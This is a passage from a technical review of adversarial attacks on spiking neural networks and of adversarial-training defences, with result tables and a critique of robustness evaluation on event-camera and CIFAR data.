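| β | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Robust accuracy | Median changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.23% | 98.19% | 1.4% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36% | 98.78% | 1.0% | 511 |
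| 0.05 | 75.27% | 97.65% | 1.8% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16% | 95.46% | 3.3% | 1,316 |

Büchel and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy at 0.01 to better generalisation. They may be right, but the table has one network per setting, so the two-point difference could also be due to chance in training. For the same reason, the peak of 1,434 at 0.05 isn't good evidence that 0.05 protects better than 0.1. The broader pattern is clearer, since both larger weights roughly tripled the median and lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

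These weights are small compared with the usual value for photographs, which is 6, or 60 times the largest one here. Larger weights might have given more protection, but clean accuracy was already falling.

### Three times the changes, almost the same success rate

The team takes the larger number of changes as a sign of robustness and isn't concerned by the attack's success rate, since SpikeFool looks for a solution "no matter the costs". Someone who wants the recogniser to give the right answer could reasonably disagree, because training raised accuracy under attack from 1.4% to 3.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 6 points.

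Much of the disagreement disappears once the attacker has a limit. Let $n(x)$ be the number of cells that the attack changes to fool the network on input $x$, counting a failed attack as infinite. The success rate of an attacker who may change at most $k$ cells is then at least

$$\text{ASR}(k) = \text{share of inputs with } n(x) \le k.$$

The success rate in the table is the value of this curve with no limit on $k$. The median is the value of $k$ at which the curve reaches 50%. Roughly speaking, adversarial training moved the curve far to the right here but hardly changed its final value.

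With no limit, the attacker can replace a recording of a hand clap with one of a wave, which any useful classifier should then label as a wave. A competent attack without a cap should therefore succeed close to 100% of the time against any network, however robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that failure under these conditions suggests a problem with the attack. SpikeFool failed on 4.54% of slices at a weight of 0.1, which is better evidence that its search got stuck than that those slices were safe.

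A test with a fixed budget would give a different result. If the attacker may change 438 cells, SpikeFool fools the undefended network on half of the slices it had classified correctly, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 40%. The network trained with a weight of 0.1 must keep at least 37% at this budget, because the median number of changes SpikeFool needs to fool it is much higher. It does better than the undefended network if SpikeFool fools it on fewer than 46% of the slices it had classified correctly, which seems very likely. With a budget of several thousand cells, both networks would probably fail almost completely. Publishing the full curve of robust accuracy against budget would show where the defence stops helping.

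It is hard to say which budget is realistic. Judging by the chip experiment, a slice holds very roughly 10,000 events, so the median rose from about 4% of them to about 13%. The increase could matter if someone checks the recordings for unusual activity, but it matters much less against a flickering light, which can add a great many events without extra effort. Büchel and colleagues didn't report testing the trained networks against their patches. A count of added and removed events is also a poor guide to how well the networks would resist an attack like Yu and colleagues', which only moves events in time.

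Crediting the threefold increase to training also assumes that SpikeFool searches equally well on every network, since its counts are only upper limits on the smallest change that would succeed. On a single undefended network, changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 raised the median from 116 to 311, which is nearly as large a factor. If training made the surrogate gradients less informative, some of the increase could come from a poorer search. A fairer comparison would run several attacks with settings tuned to each network and keep the smallest successful change for each slice.

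### Later attacks on raw events

Yao, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, independently tested SpikeFool on deeper networks and found that its gradients often vanished, which is evidence that its search can fail. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on binary grids.

| Dataset | Undefended network | SpikeFool | Liang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
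|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS Gesture | SEW ResNet-34 | 60.40% | 97.99% | 97.14% |
| DVS Gesture | Spiking ResNet-18 | 41.69% | 98.12% | 97.44% |
| N-MNIST | SEW ResNet-34 | 85.15% | 100% | 100% |
| N-MNIST | Spiking ResNet-18 | 71.29% | 99.10% | 98.63% |

The second gesture network has no defence, but anyone who tested it with SpikeFool alone would conclude that it resists more than half of all attacks.

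Yao and colleagues designed their own attack mainly for raw events, because a deployed system may accept only events and build the grid internally. *Generating Adversarial Events* (2026) likewise blames the non-differentiable conversion of event data for holding back this kind of attack. At each position in space and time, the attack chooses between an OFF event, no event and an ON event. It keeps a score $\alpha_j$ for each option and computes

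$$\hat p_j = \frac{\exp((\alpha_j+g_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_l \exp((\alpha_l+g_l)/\kappa)},$$

where the $g_j$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. Choosing the option with the largest $\alpha_j+g_j$ is the same as drawing one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The network receives the chosen option, a whole event or nothing, while the gradient passes through the smooth $\hat p_j$. This technique, called Gumbel-Softmax, lets ordinary gradient descent adjust discrete choices. A lower temperature $\kappa$ brings the smooth version closer to the discrete one but makes the gradients more erratic. The attack averages gradients over 40 draws.

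A recording has too many possible event positions to search them all, so the attack considers only those that hold an event in the recording itself or in a recording of the target gesture. On raw gesture data, it made SEW ResNet-34 classify 86.67% of recordings as the target gesture, and Spiking ResNet-18 62.22%. Without the positions from the target gesture, the rate for SEW ResNet-34 fell to 20.65%.

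Yao and colleagues call the changes subtle and report that the number of events changed by less than 20%, but that figure leaves out replacements. An average gesture recording in their sample had about 319,000 events, and the attack altered about 346,000 positions. Because there are so many changes, and many are borrowed from the target gesture, some altered recordings may really resemble that gesture. SpikeFool's few hundred changes in a short slice are a much more demanding test of a classifier.

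Raptis and Stratigopoulos also use Gumbel-Softmax, but on grids with 1-millisecond bins. They report 100% success on N-MNIST and DVS Gesture with smaller changes than either SpikeFool or the spike-compatible attack. They measure size as the share of all cells changed, which makes changes on finer grids look smaller. Their average of 0.0018% on gestures is about 855 cells, more than SpikeFool changed, though their recordings are about seven times longer. They calculated SpikeFool's share by assuming 145 bins, but Büchel and colleagues describe 20. On N-MNIST, where the recordings are equally long, their attack does seem to need fewer changes, about 212 on average compared with SpikeFool's median of 256.

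Raptis and Stratigopoulos mention adversarial training as a possible defence that takes more computing time and lowers clean accuracy, but they don't test it. Yao and colleagues attacked a defended gesture network, but its designers had trained it for a provable bound instead of using adversarial training. PGD succeeded on 52.70% of recordings with this network and 78.40% with an undefended one, while Yao and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 46.83% and 65.61%. The comparison doesn't include the defended network's clean accuracy, so these rates can't be converted to robust accuracy. The defence lowered PGD's success rate by almost 26 points and TRADES lowered SpikeFool's by less than 3, but these drops aren't directly comparable because PGD normally works within a fixed budget and SpikeFool can keep adding events.

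## Adversarial training of deep spiking networks

Most methods for adversarially training deep spiking networks come from work on photographs. A PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 reduces an undefended spiking network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, while adversarially trained networks keep about 4% to 37%. Some of these networks looked more robust in their designers' first tests because the attack used the same surrogate gradient as training.

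### A two-layer network with exact gradients

The earliest experiment avoided surrogate gradients altogether. Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, used a network with one input neuron for each pixel of a 16 by 16 image, one output neuron for each class and nothing in between. Its neurons spike at random, with a probability $\sigma(u)$ that rises smoothly with the membrane potential $u$. The log-probability that an output neuron produces a particular spike train $y$ is

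$$\log p(y\,|\,x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log \sigma(u_t) + (1-y_t)\log(1-\sigma(u_t))\,\big],$$

which has an exact derivative with respect to every weight. Training makes it likely that the correct class's neuron spikes at every fourth step and that the others stay silent.

The attack targets the network's least likely class. It tries adding or removing each input spike in turn, keeps the single change that most favours that class, and repeats until it has used up its budget. For adversarial training, Bagheri and colleagues replaced each training image with the result of this attack on the current network.

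They tested the method on handwritten fives and sevens from USPS, a set of scanned postal digits. Each input spans eight time steps and has 2,048 cells. Flipping ten spikes, about 0.5% of the cells, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 45%, which is worse than guessing between the two digits. The network trained against ten flips kept 87% accuracy. Training against flips also protected it from an attacker who could only remove spikes.

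In another test, each pixel produced a single spike, with brighter pixels spiking earlier. Five flips cut accuracy to 34.2%. Adversarial training raised it to 77.5% when the training attack could change any of the eight time steps, and to 60.3% when it could change only the first. Training against changes to the first step therefore gave some protection against changes to later steps, but much less than training against changes to all eight.

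The images were encoded as spikes, and the attacker could only add or remove whole spikes, so the test is closer to an attack on a binary event grid than most later work is. The search doesn't scale, though. Ten flips take up to 20,480 trials per training image, and one flip on Yu and colleagues' gesture grids would take up to 327,680.

### Why depth makes it harder

Deep spiking networks usually receive photographs through direct coding, which feeds the same pixel values at every time step, as a constant current, into a first layer that turns them into spikes. Direct coding needs far fewer time steps than Poisson coding, but it removes the randomness that can hide a small change. In *HIRE-SNN*, Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) found that undefended networks of this kind were often easier to fool than conventional ones. On CIFAR-100, an eleven-layer spiking network kept 2.9% accuracy under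 seven-step PGD, compared with 8.2% for its conventional counterpart.

Each attack step has to run through all the time steps, which is slow, so most designers have used only one attack step in training. They have also kept the perturbation budget in training small, usually 2/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, report that larger budgets made their training unstable.

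The search for adversarial examples during training also relies on surrogate gradients, which causes a further problem. A network can reduce its training loss either by becoming harder to fool or by changing so that a search using that surrogate no longer finds its adversarial examples. Özdenizci and Legenstein argue that direct adversarial training produces networks biased towards the training surrogate, which leaves them vulnerable to an attacker who uses a different one.

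### Noise that changes between time steps

Kundu and colleagues' method gets its adversarial examples almost for free. Ordinary training shows a spiking network the same image at every time step and then updates the weights once. HIRE-SNN divides the time steps into periods, usually two, and adds different noise to the image in each. After each period it updates both the weights and the noise. For each pixel, the noise $\kappa$ changes by

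$$\kappa \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\kappa + \epsilon_s\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}),\,-\epsilon_t,\,+\epsilon_t\big),$$

where $\epsilon_s$ is the step and $\epsilon_t$ the limit. The input gradient comes from the same backward pass as the weight gradients, so it costs no extra training time. Updating more often also reduces memory use by up to about 25%.

The noise is a weak attack. In the first period, each image carries noise that the method computed for different images in the previous batch. Only the second period's noise depends on the image itself. The step size equals the noise limit, so leftover noise with the wrong sign goes to zero instead of reaching the opposite limit. The limits, between 0.008 and 0.025, are also below the test budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

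Kundu and colleagues converted conventional networks into spiking ones and trained those for 30 epochs. The table compares HIRE-SNN with ordinary spiking training under a seven-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, HIRE-SNN | PGD, ordinary | PGD, HIRE-SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG5 | 87.9% | 87.5% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet12 | 91.9% | 90.3% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
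| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 65.6% | 65.1% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet12 | 61.9% | 58.9% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The gains under PGD are below five points. The larger gains in the paper's abstract, 13.7 points under FGSM and 10.1 under PGD, come from black-box tests. Random noise of similar size gave no noticeable protection, so the direction of the noise matters.

The team checked for Athalye and colleagues' five signs of gradient masking and found none. They also ran PGD for more steps, and accuracy levelled off after about 40. They expected that if gradients were masked, a longer attack would break the defence completely. That reasoning works for random gradient errors, which average out over many steps, but a surrogate gradient's errors can be systematic, in which case a longer attack keeps moving in the same poor direction.

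### Limiting how much each layer amplifies a change

In *SNN-RAT*, Ding, Bu and colleagues combined single-step adversarial training with a constraint on the weights. For each batch, they picked one of four attacks at random. These were FGSM and RFGSM, which takes a random step before the gradient step, each with two ways of computing gradients. One was backpropagation through time. The other was a faster approximation that replaces each neuron's spikes with its average firing rate and skips the chain of time steps. In their timings, backpropagation through time took nearly three times as long as the approximation.

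The weight constraint is meant to stop a small disturbance from growing as it passes through the layers. Ding and colleagues measure the disturbance in layer $l$ by $D_l^2$, the number of spikes that differ between the clean and the attacked input. For a layer with weights $W_l$ and threshold $\theta$, they prove that

$$D_l^2 \le \frac{\Lambda_l^2}{\theta^2}\,D_{l-1}^2 + \Gamma_l, \qquad \Lambda_l = \max_{s\neq 0}\frac{\|W_l s\|_2}{\|s\|_2},$$

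where each entry of $s$ is −1, 0 or 1, because the difference between two spike patterns can take only those values. $\Lambda_l$ is hard to compute but can't exceed the largest singular value of $W_l$, the most that the layer can stretch any input. After each update, the training therefore pulls all the singular values towards 1:

$$W \leftarrow W - \beta\,(WW^{\mathsf T}W - W).$$

Every update changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma - \beta(\sigma^3-\sigma)$. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value of 2 falls to 1.994 and a value of 0.5 rises slightly.

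The theorem itself doesn't guarantee any robustness, because the added term $\Gamma_l$ is too large. For a layer of $N$ neurons without leak and $T$ time steps,

$$\Gamma_l = N\,T(T+1)\left[\frac{\gamma}{\theta} + \left(\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is at least as large as the strongest input that the weights can give any neuron in one step. A neuron that reaches its threshold within $T$ steps must receive at least $\theta/T$ in one of them. $\Gamma_l$ is therefore at least $N(T+1)^2/T$, or about 10.1 differing spikes per neuron when $T$ is 8. But a neuron can spike at most eight times in eight steps, so the bound allows every spike in the layer to change. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of $\Gamma_l$ is very loose. A useful guarantee needs a different kind of training, which Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network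 Against Adversarial Perturbation*, pursued for spiking networks.

The evidence for the constraint is therefore experimental. In a regularised network, the distance between clean and attacked spikes was smaller in every layer. The team also trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 using each part of the method separately and a training budget of 2/255, then attacked them with seven-step PGD at 8/255.

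| Adversarial examples | Weight constraint | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.06% | 0.04% |
| No | Yes | 91.09% | 0.85% |
| Yes | No | 92.04% | 16.63% |
| Yes | Yes | 90.74% | 21.16% |

Adversarial examples account for most of the gain, and the constraint adds another 4.5 points. But both gains depend on how the attacker computes gradients. When Ding and colleagues ran PGD with the firing-rate approximation, the same fully trained network kept 34.86% accuracy. The choice of gradient changed accuracy by almost 14 points, three times the effect of the constraint.

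### Starting from a robust conventional network

Özdenizci and Legenstein moved the difficult part of the training out of the spiking network. Conventional networks have exact gradients and no time steps, so they are much easier to train against a strong attack. The method has four stages:

1. Adversarially train a conventional network, with ten PGD steps per update and usually a budget of 2/255.
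2. Copy its weights into a spiking network with the same structure, putting integrate-and-fire neurons in place of the usual activation functions.
3. Run training images through the network to set each layer's firing threshold. The threshold starts near the top of the range of inputs that the layer receives, then shrinks to 30% or 10% of that value so that enough spikes get through.
4. Fine-tune the weights and thresholds for 60 to 80 epochs with a TRADES loss.

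The fine-tuning again uses a single attack step to save time. From a clean image $x$, it computes

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(z), \qquad \tilde{x} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big),$$

where $z$ is random noise. TRADES then uses $\tilde{x}$ as the attacked input. With a budget of 2/255 and $\alpha$ half of that, every pixel first moves by 1/255 in a random direction and then by 1/255 in the direction that changes the output most.

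The whole procedure takes about as long as direct training. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, training the conventional network took about 11 hours and the fine-tuning took 10.5, compared with 23 hours for SNN-RAT.

### An attack with nineteen gradients

Özdenizci and Legenstein also changed how they tested the networks. Earlier designers had usually attacked with the surrogate gradient from training, but a white-box attacker can use any surrogate. The two researchers therefore ran each attack 19 times on every image, with a different way of computing gradients each time:

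- a triangular surrogate with five different widths
- an exponential surrogate with six combinations of height and steepness
- a rectangular surrogate with five widths
- a surrogate that passes the gradient through every neuron unchanged
- the firing-rate approximation from SNN-RAT
- a backward pass that treats the spiking neurons as conventional ones.

The attack succeeds on an image if any of the 19 versions fools the network. This is fair because an attacker with a copy of the network can check which version worked. Any drop in accuracy therefore means the original attack missed some adversarial examples.

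The table shows how far each score fell at a budget of 8/255. "Standard" and "TRADES" refer to the adversarial training method used on the conventional network before conversion.

| Dataset | Spiking network | PGD steps | Training surrogate only | All 19 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SNN-RAT | 7 | 21.16% | 13.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Converted, standard | 20 | 37.42% | 13.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Converted, TRADES | 20 | 62.03% | 19.65% |
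| CIFAR-100 | SNN-RAT | 7 | 11.31% | 7.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | Converted, standard | 20 | 12.56% | 7.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | Converted, TRADES | 20 | 12.97% | 7.79% |

SNN-RAT lost about a third of its reported robust accuracy. The converted networks lost more on CIFAR-10, so the old test would have made the new method look much better than it is. That test would also have made spiking look like a strong defence, because the conventional network behind the 62.03% figure kept only 32.94% accuracy under the same number of PGD steps.

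In Özdenizci and Legenstein's results, a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Adversarial images computed on the conventional TRADES network reduced the accuracy of its spiking version to 38.18%, while the white-box attack with the training surrogate reduced it only to 62.03%. With the full set of gradients, the white-box attack reduced accuracy to 19.65%, well below the black-box figure, so the warning sign disappeared.

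No surrogate gradient works best for every network. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM with some of the 19 gradients.

| Gradient | SNN-RAT | Converted, standard | Converted, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, width 1 (used in training) | 45.01% | 53.61% | 71.50% |
| Triangle, width 0.5 | 82.20% | 39.25% | 52.09% |
| Exponential, usual settings | 36.91% | 69.65% | 79.66% |
| Firing-rate approximation | 51.46% | 41.33% | 46.68% |
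| All 19 together | 32.80% | 33.94% | 41.42% |

Halving the width of the triangular surrogate makes the attack much stronger against both converted networks but nearly useless against SNN-RAT. A tester who tuned the surrogate on one network and reused it on the others could easily rank the networks by robustness in the wrong order.

Even testing with 19 surrogate gradients gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because each version of the attack uses one surrogate throughout, whereas an attacker could switch surrogates during the search or design a better one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues have since retested several kinds of adversarial training with more accurate gradients.

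### What conversion contributes

Özdenizci and Legenstein trained variants of the CIFAR-10 network to see which parts of their method mattered. The accuracies under attack in this table come from 20-step PGD with the full set of gradients and a budget of 8/255.

| Starting weights | Spiking training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TRADES, single-step | 91.75% | 6.70% |
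| Ordinary conventional network | TRADES, single-step | 93.53% | 0.74% |
| Adversarially trained conventional network | Ordinary | 92.18% | 10.03% |
| Adversarially trained conventional network | TRADES, single-step | 92.14% | 13.18% |

The third row is the most informative because a network that started from robust weights and trained without further adversarial examples was more robust than one trained with TRADES from the beginning. Adversarial fine-tuning then added about three points. The method in the second row resembles HIRE-SNN, which also starts from an ordinary conventional network, though the loss and other details differ.

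Converting the adversarially trained conventional network in the last two rows to a spiking one lost some robustness. The conventional network kept 21.15% accuracy under 20-step PGD, eight points more than its spiking version. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on the spiking network made many more attempts but used only approximate gradients. Özdenizci and Legenstein report no white-box advantage for spiking networks.

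The result changes under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that help the attack. After 5,000 queries per image, the spiking network kept 50.2% accuracy, SNN-RAT 46.3% and the conventional source network about 33%. Many small changes may leave the spikes unaltered, which would make it hard for a random search to find changes that help. But the white-box attack found adversarial versions of most of the images that survived Square Attack, so the 50.2% reflects the difficulty of the search rather than robustness.

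The networks do much better at the budget they trained on. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD with all 19 gradients after fine-tuning at 2/255.

| Conventional network's training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.22% | 22.44% | 0.74% |
| Standard adversarial | 70.02% | 46.59% | 13.18% |
| TRADES | 72.00% | 51.47% | 19.65% |

At 2/255, robust starting weights add 11 to 13 points to accuracy. At 4/255 they more than double it, and at 8/255 they give the network some robustness where it would otherwise have almost none. Training the conventional network at 8/255 from the start, with a heavier penalty during fine-tuning, raised the spiking network's accuracy at that budget to 26.90%. Direct training can't easily use such a large budget, which gives conversion a clear advantage.

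The advantage is smaller on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes. At a budget of 4/255, the converted network reached 55.98% clean accuracy and 17.82% under PGD, compared with 52.76% and 16.63% for SNN-RAT. An earlier network that used Poisson coding and no adversarial training kept 11.88% accuracy under attack. But that attack averaged the gradient over only two random draws, and averaging over more might have lowered the figure considerably.

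### Removing most of the connections

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig et al., 2025) extended the conversion method to networks with up to 99% of their weights removed to save energy and memory. Removing weights usually makes robustness harder to achieve, since robust networks need extra capacity.

The choice of weights to remove is part of the adversarial training. Simple pruning deletes the smallest weights, which takes no account of how much each one helps under attack. Schmolli and colleagues instead give every weight a separate importance score and train the scores, with the weights themselves fixed, to solve

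$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x};\,m(s)\odot\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $m(s)$ is a mask that keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero. The mask can therefore keep a small weight if the network's robustness to attack depends on it. The method then trains the remaining weights further, converts the network to a spiking one and fine-tunes it with the mask fixed.

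Schmolli and colleagues estimate that the resulting networks are up to 8.6 times more energy-efficient than dense spiking networks. They found direct adversarial training infeasible for very sparse spiking networks, so there is a practical need for conversion here. All the tests used static images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the attacker again tried a range of surrogates.

### Penalising the input gradient

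Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, train the spiking network directly but add a penalty to the loss. The penalty follows from their bound on the ratio between a network's vulnerability to attack and its vulnerability to random noise, which Luu later used to explain natural resistance. The bound depends on how many input values have a nonzero gradient, so the ideal loss would be

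$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \text{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|_0,$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class, calculated against its strongest rival only. Counting nonzero values is impractical in training, so Liu and colleagues replace the count with the sum of absolute values. Differentiating that sum would mean backpropagating through a gradient, and their spiking networks failed to train that way. They therefore estimate the sum by taking a small step $h$ in the direction $d$ of the gradient's signs:

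$$\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|_1 \approx \left|\frac{f_y(x+h\,d)-f_y(x)}{h}\right|.$$

The approximation changes what the method does, because the sum of absolute values measures the gradient's size as well as its sparsity. A network can therefore reduce the sum by shrinking every entry equally. This is arguably more useful, because how far an attack can move the class score depends on the gradient's size, not just its sparsity. The penalty also resembles a one-step version of TRADES, since both compare the outputs on two nearby inputs. Liu and colleagues consider it different from adversarial training because it uses the step only to estimate a slope.

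Their informal explanation suggests that the method might be masking gradients. They hope to place each image near a local minimum so that gradient-based attacks can't find adversarial examples, but such attacks also fail on a network that only masks its gradients. Two facts suggest that the method does more than this. The penalty compares the spiking network's real outputs, so it doesn't merely shrink a surrogate. The method also helps against random noise, which doesn't depend on gradients. With noise of up to 0.1 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 67.5% to 86.3%.

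Liu and colleagues tested the networks with a smaller set of four gradients and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. The table shows results for a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with 50-step PGD at 8/255.

| Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.89% | 0.00% |
| No | Yes | 90.97% | 14.62% |
| Yes | No | 86.57% | 11.70% |
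| Yes | Yes | 85.63% | 36.74% |

The combination is much more robust than either part alone, but it loses over eight points of clean accuracy. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced the combined network's accuracy to 29.03% in only ten steps. The 50-step attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples.

### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

Newer methods act more directly on the membrane potential. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identified neurons near the threshold as the main weakness of directly trained networks. Their method, threshold guarding, keeps potentials away from the threshold and adds noise to the neurons. Another method regularises the distribution of membrane potentials.

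Moving potentials away from the threshold should make the spikes harder to change, but it also weakens the attacker's gradient. A triangular surrogate of width 1 is zero for any neuron more than 1 away from its threshold, so an attack using that surrogate gets no gradient through the neuron, even if a slightly larger change would make it spike. A fair test of this defence needs wider surrogates and, if the neurons are noisy, gradients averaged over many random draws.

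The robust temporal self-ensemble, another 2026 method, treats one network's time steps as members of an ensemble. An attack on it should target all the steps together, for the same reason that an attack on Li's vote should target all the latencies.

### The main methods compared

The table gives results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and the 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100, except for HIRE-SNN, which used VGG5 and VGG11. All attacks are white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255, and all methods except HIRE-SNN trained the spiking network at 2/255.

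| Dataset | Method | PGD steps in test | Gradients tried | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HIRE-SNN | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNN-RAT, original test | 7 | 1 | 90.74% | 21.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNN-RAT, tested by Özdenizci and Legenstein | 20 | 19 | 90.74% | 10.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNN-RAT, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 90.44% | 6.41% |
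| CIFAR-10 | Conversion from a TRADES network | 20 | 19 | 91.39% | 19.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with five-step PGD | 50 | 4 | 89.97% | 14.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with gradient penalty | 50 | 4 | 85.91% | 27.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | HIRE-SNN | 7 | 1 | 65.1% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNN-RAT, original test | 7 | 1 | 69.32% | 11.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNN-RAT, tested by Özdenizci and Legenstein | 20 | 19 | 69.32% | 6.04% |
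| CIFAR-100 | SNN-RAT, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 69.10% | 3.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Conversion from a TRADES network | 20 | 19 | 67.84% | 7.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training with five-step PGD | 50 | 4 | 67.37% | 7.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same with gradient penalty | 50 | 4 | 60.37% | 18.11% |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, networks given plain adversarial training with five PGD steps were more than twice as robust as those trained with SNN-RAT on both datasets. SNN-RAT has the weight constraint but uses only one attack step in training, so a stronger training attack probably matters more than the constraint. Conversion fits this pattern because it lets the conventional network train against ten steps.

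The gradient penalty gives the highest robust accuracy in the table. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy under attack by about 10 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 7. On CIFAR-10, conversion from a network trained at 8/255 comes within a point of the gradient penalty's robust accuracy, though the two tests used different attacks.

### Noise on event frames

Of the methods with results reported here, only Liu and colleagues' was tested on event-camera data. They divided each CIFAR10-DVS recording into ten frames, trained VGG-11 networks with ten time steps, and attacked the frames with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. For adversarial training, they used FGSM at 2/255.

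| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.4% | 37.3% | 27.9% |
| Adversarial | 76.8% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Both | 75.6% | 64.6% | 61.2% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under PGD by 47, a far better trade-off than on photographs. Adding the gradient penalty raises accuracy under PGD by almost ten more points and lowers clean accuracy by about one point.

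The attack, however, doesn't round its changes to whole events. If the frames hold event counts, a change of 0.031 is about a thirtieth of an event, and rounding would remove it. Such a change may be easier to learn to resist than the same change to a photograph, because a whole event is much larger. The results show that adversarial training can make a spiking network much less sensitive to small numerical changes in event frames, but they give little indication of how the network would cope with added, deleted or shifted events.

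Özdenizci and Legenstein left event data out of their tests because attacks on it require binary changes and because no pretrained conventional network is available. The lack of a pretrained network may be avoidable, since Lee and Myung adversarially trained a conventional network on N-Caltech101 recordings. However, Liu and colleagues note that conversion loses timing information and that converted networks perform poorly on event data, which would be a bigger problem for gestures.

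## Testing trained spiking networks again with more accurate gradients

Each of Özdenizci and Legenstein's 19 gradients applied the same rule to every neuron. At the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, Wang and colleagues presented an attack that adjusts the surrogate gradient for each neuron separately. A spiking network with plain adversarial training kept 24.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that reused the surrogate from training, but only 11.6% against the new attack.

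### How a surrogate gradient vanishes

With a sharpness of 2, the arctangent surrogate falls from 1 at a neuron's threshold to about 0.092 one unit away. Backpropagation multiplies these values, so a path through three layers gets a factor of about 0.0008 if each neuron on it is one unit from its threshold, compared with 1 if each is at its threshold.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack by itself. An imbalance between paths does, because the sign for a pixel can depend almost entirely on a few paths through neurons near their thresholds, even if many other paths point the other way. Those neurons should get some extra weight, since a small change can immediately alter whether they spike. But an attack with 100 steps can also push more distant neurons to their thresholds, and it needs gradients through those neurons to determine which changes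 will do so.

Some surrogates fall to exactly zero, including the triangular one, $2\max(0,\,1-|x|)$, that Wang and colleagues used to train most of their networks.

A wider surrogate gives gradients that vanish less but are less accurate. At a sharpness of 0.5, the arctangent surrogate gives a gradient of 0.25 for a neuron at the threshold and 0.15 for one a unit away, as if the two were almost equally easy to flip. Lun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a rectangular surrogate of width 1, then attacked it with several surrogates, using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 52.36% of images with the training surrogate, 27.20% with a rectangle half as wide, 64.13% with one twice as wide, and 68.56% with the arctangent.

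Lun and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained with four other fixed surrogates. The training surrogate was the best fixed choice for attacking only two of the five networks, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that white-box attacks depend heavily on the attacker's surrogate. Lun and colleagues point out that designers choose a training surrogate to improve the weights, so it needn't give good gradients for the input.

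### Gradients from firing rates

One way to avoid the chain of time steps is to look only at how often each neuron spikes. Consider neurons that don't leak, have a threshold of 1, and lose exactly 1 from their potential when they spike. Over $T$ steps, the average firing rates $r_l$ of layer $l$ are

$$r_l = W_l\,r_{l-1} - \frac{v_l(T)}{T},$$

where $v_l(T)$ is the potential left over at the end. Apart from that leftover, the rates behave much like the activations of an ordinary network. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) observed that the layers of such networks communicate mostly through firing rates, and based an attack called RGA on this. The approximation from SNN-RAT, known as BPTR, also computes gradients from average rates.

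Rates leave out the order of the inputs, which can change the number of spikes. Suppose a neuron of this kind receives an average input of 0.5 over four steps. It spikes once if the inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, twice if they are a steady 0.5, and three times if they are 1, 1, 1 and −1.

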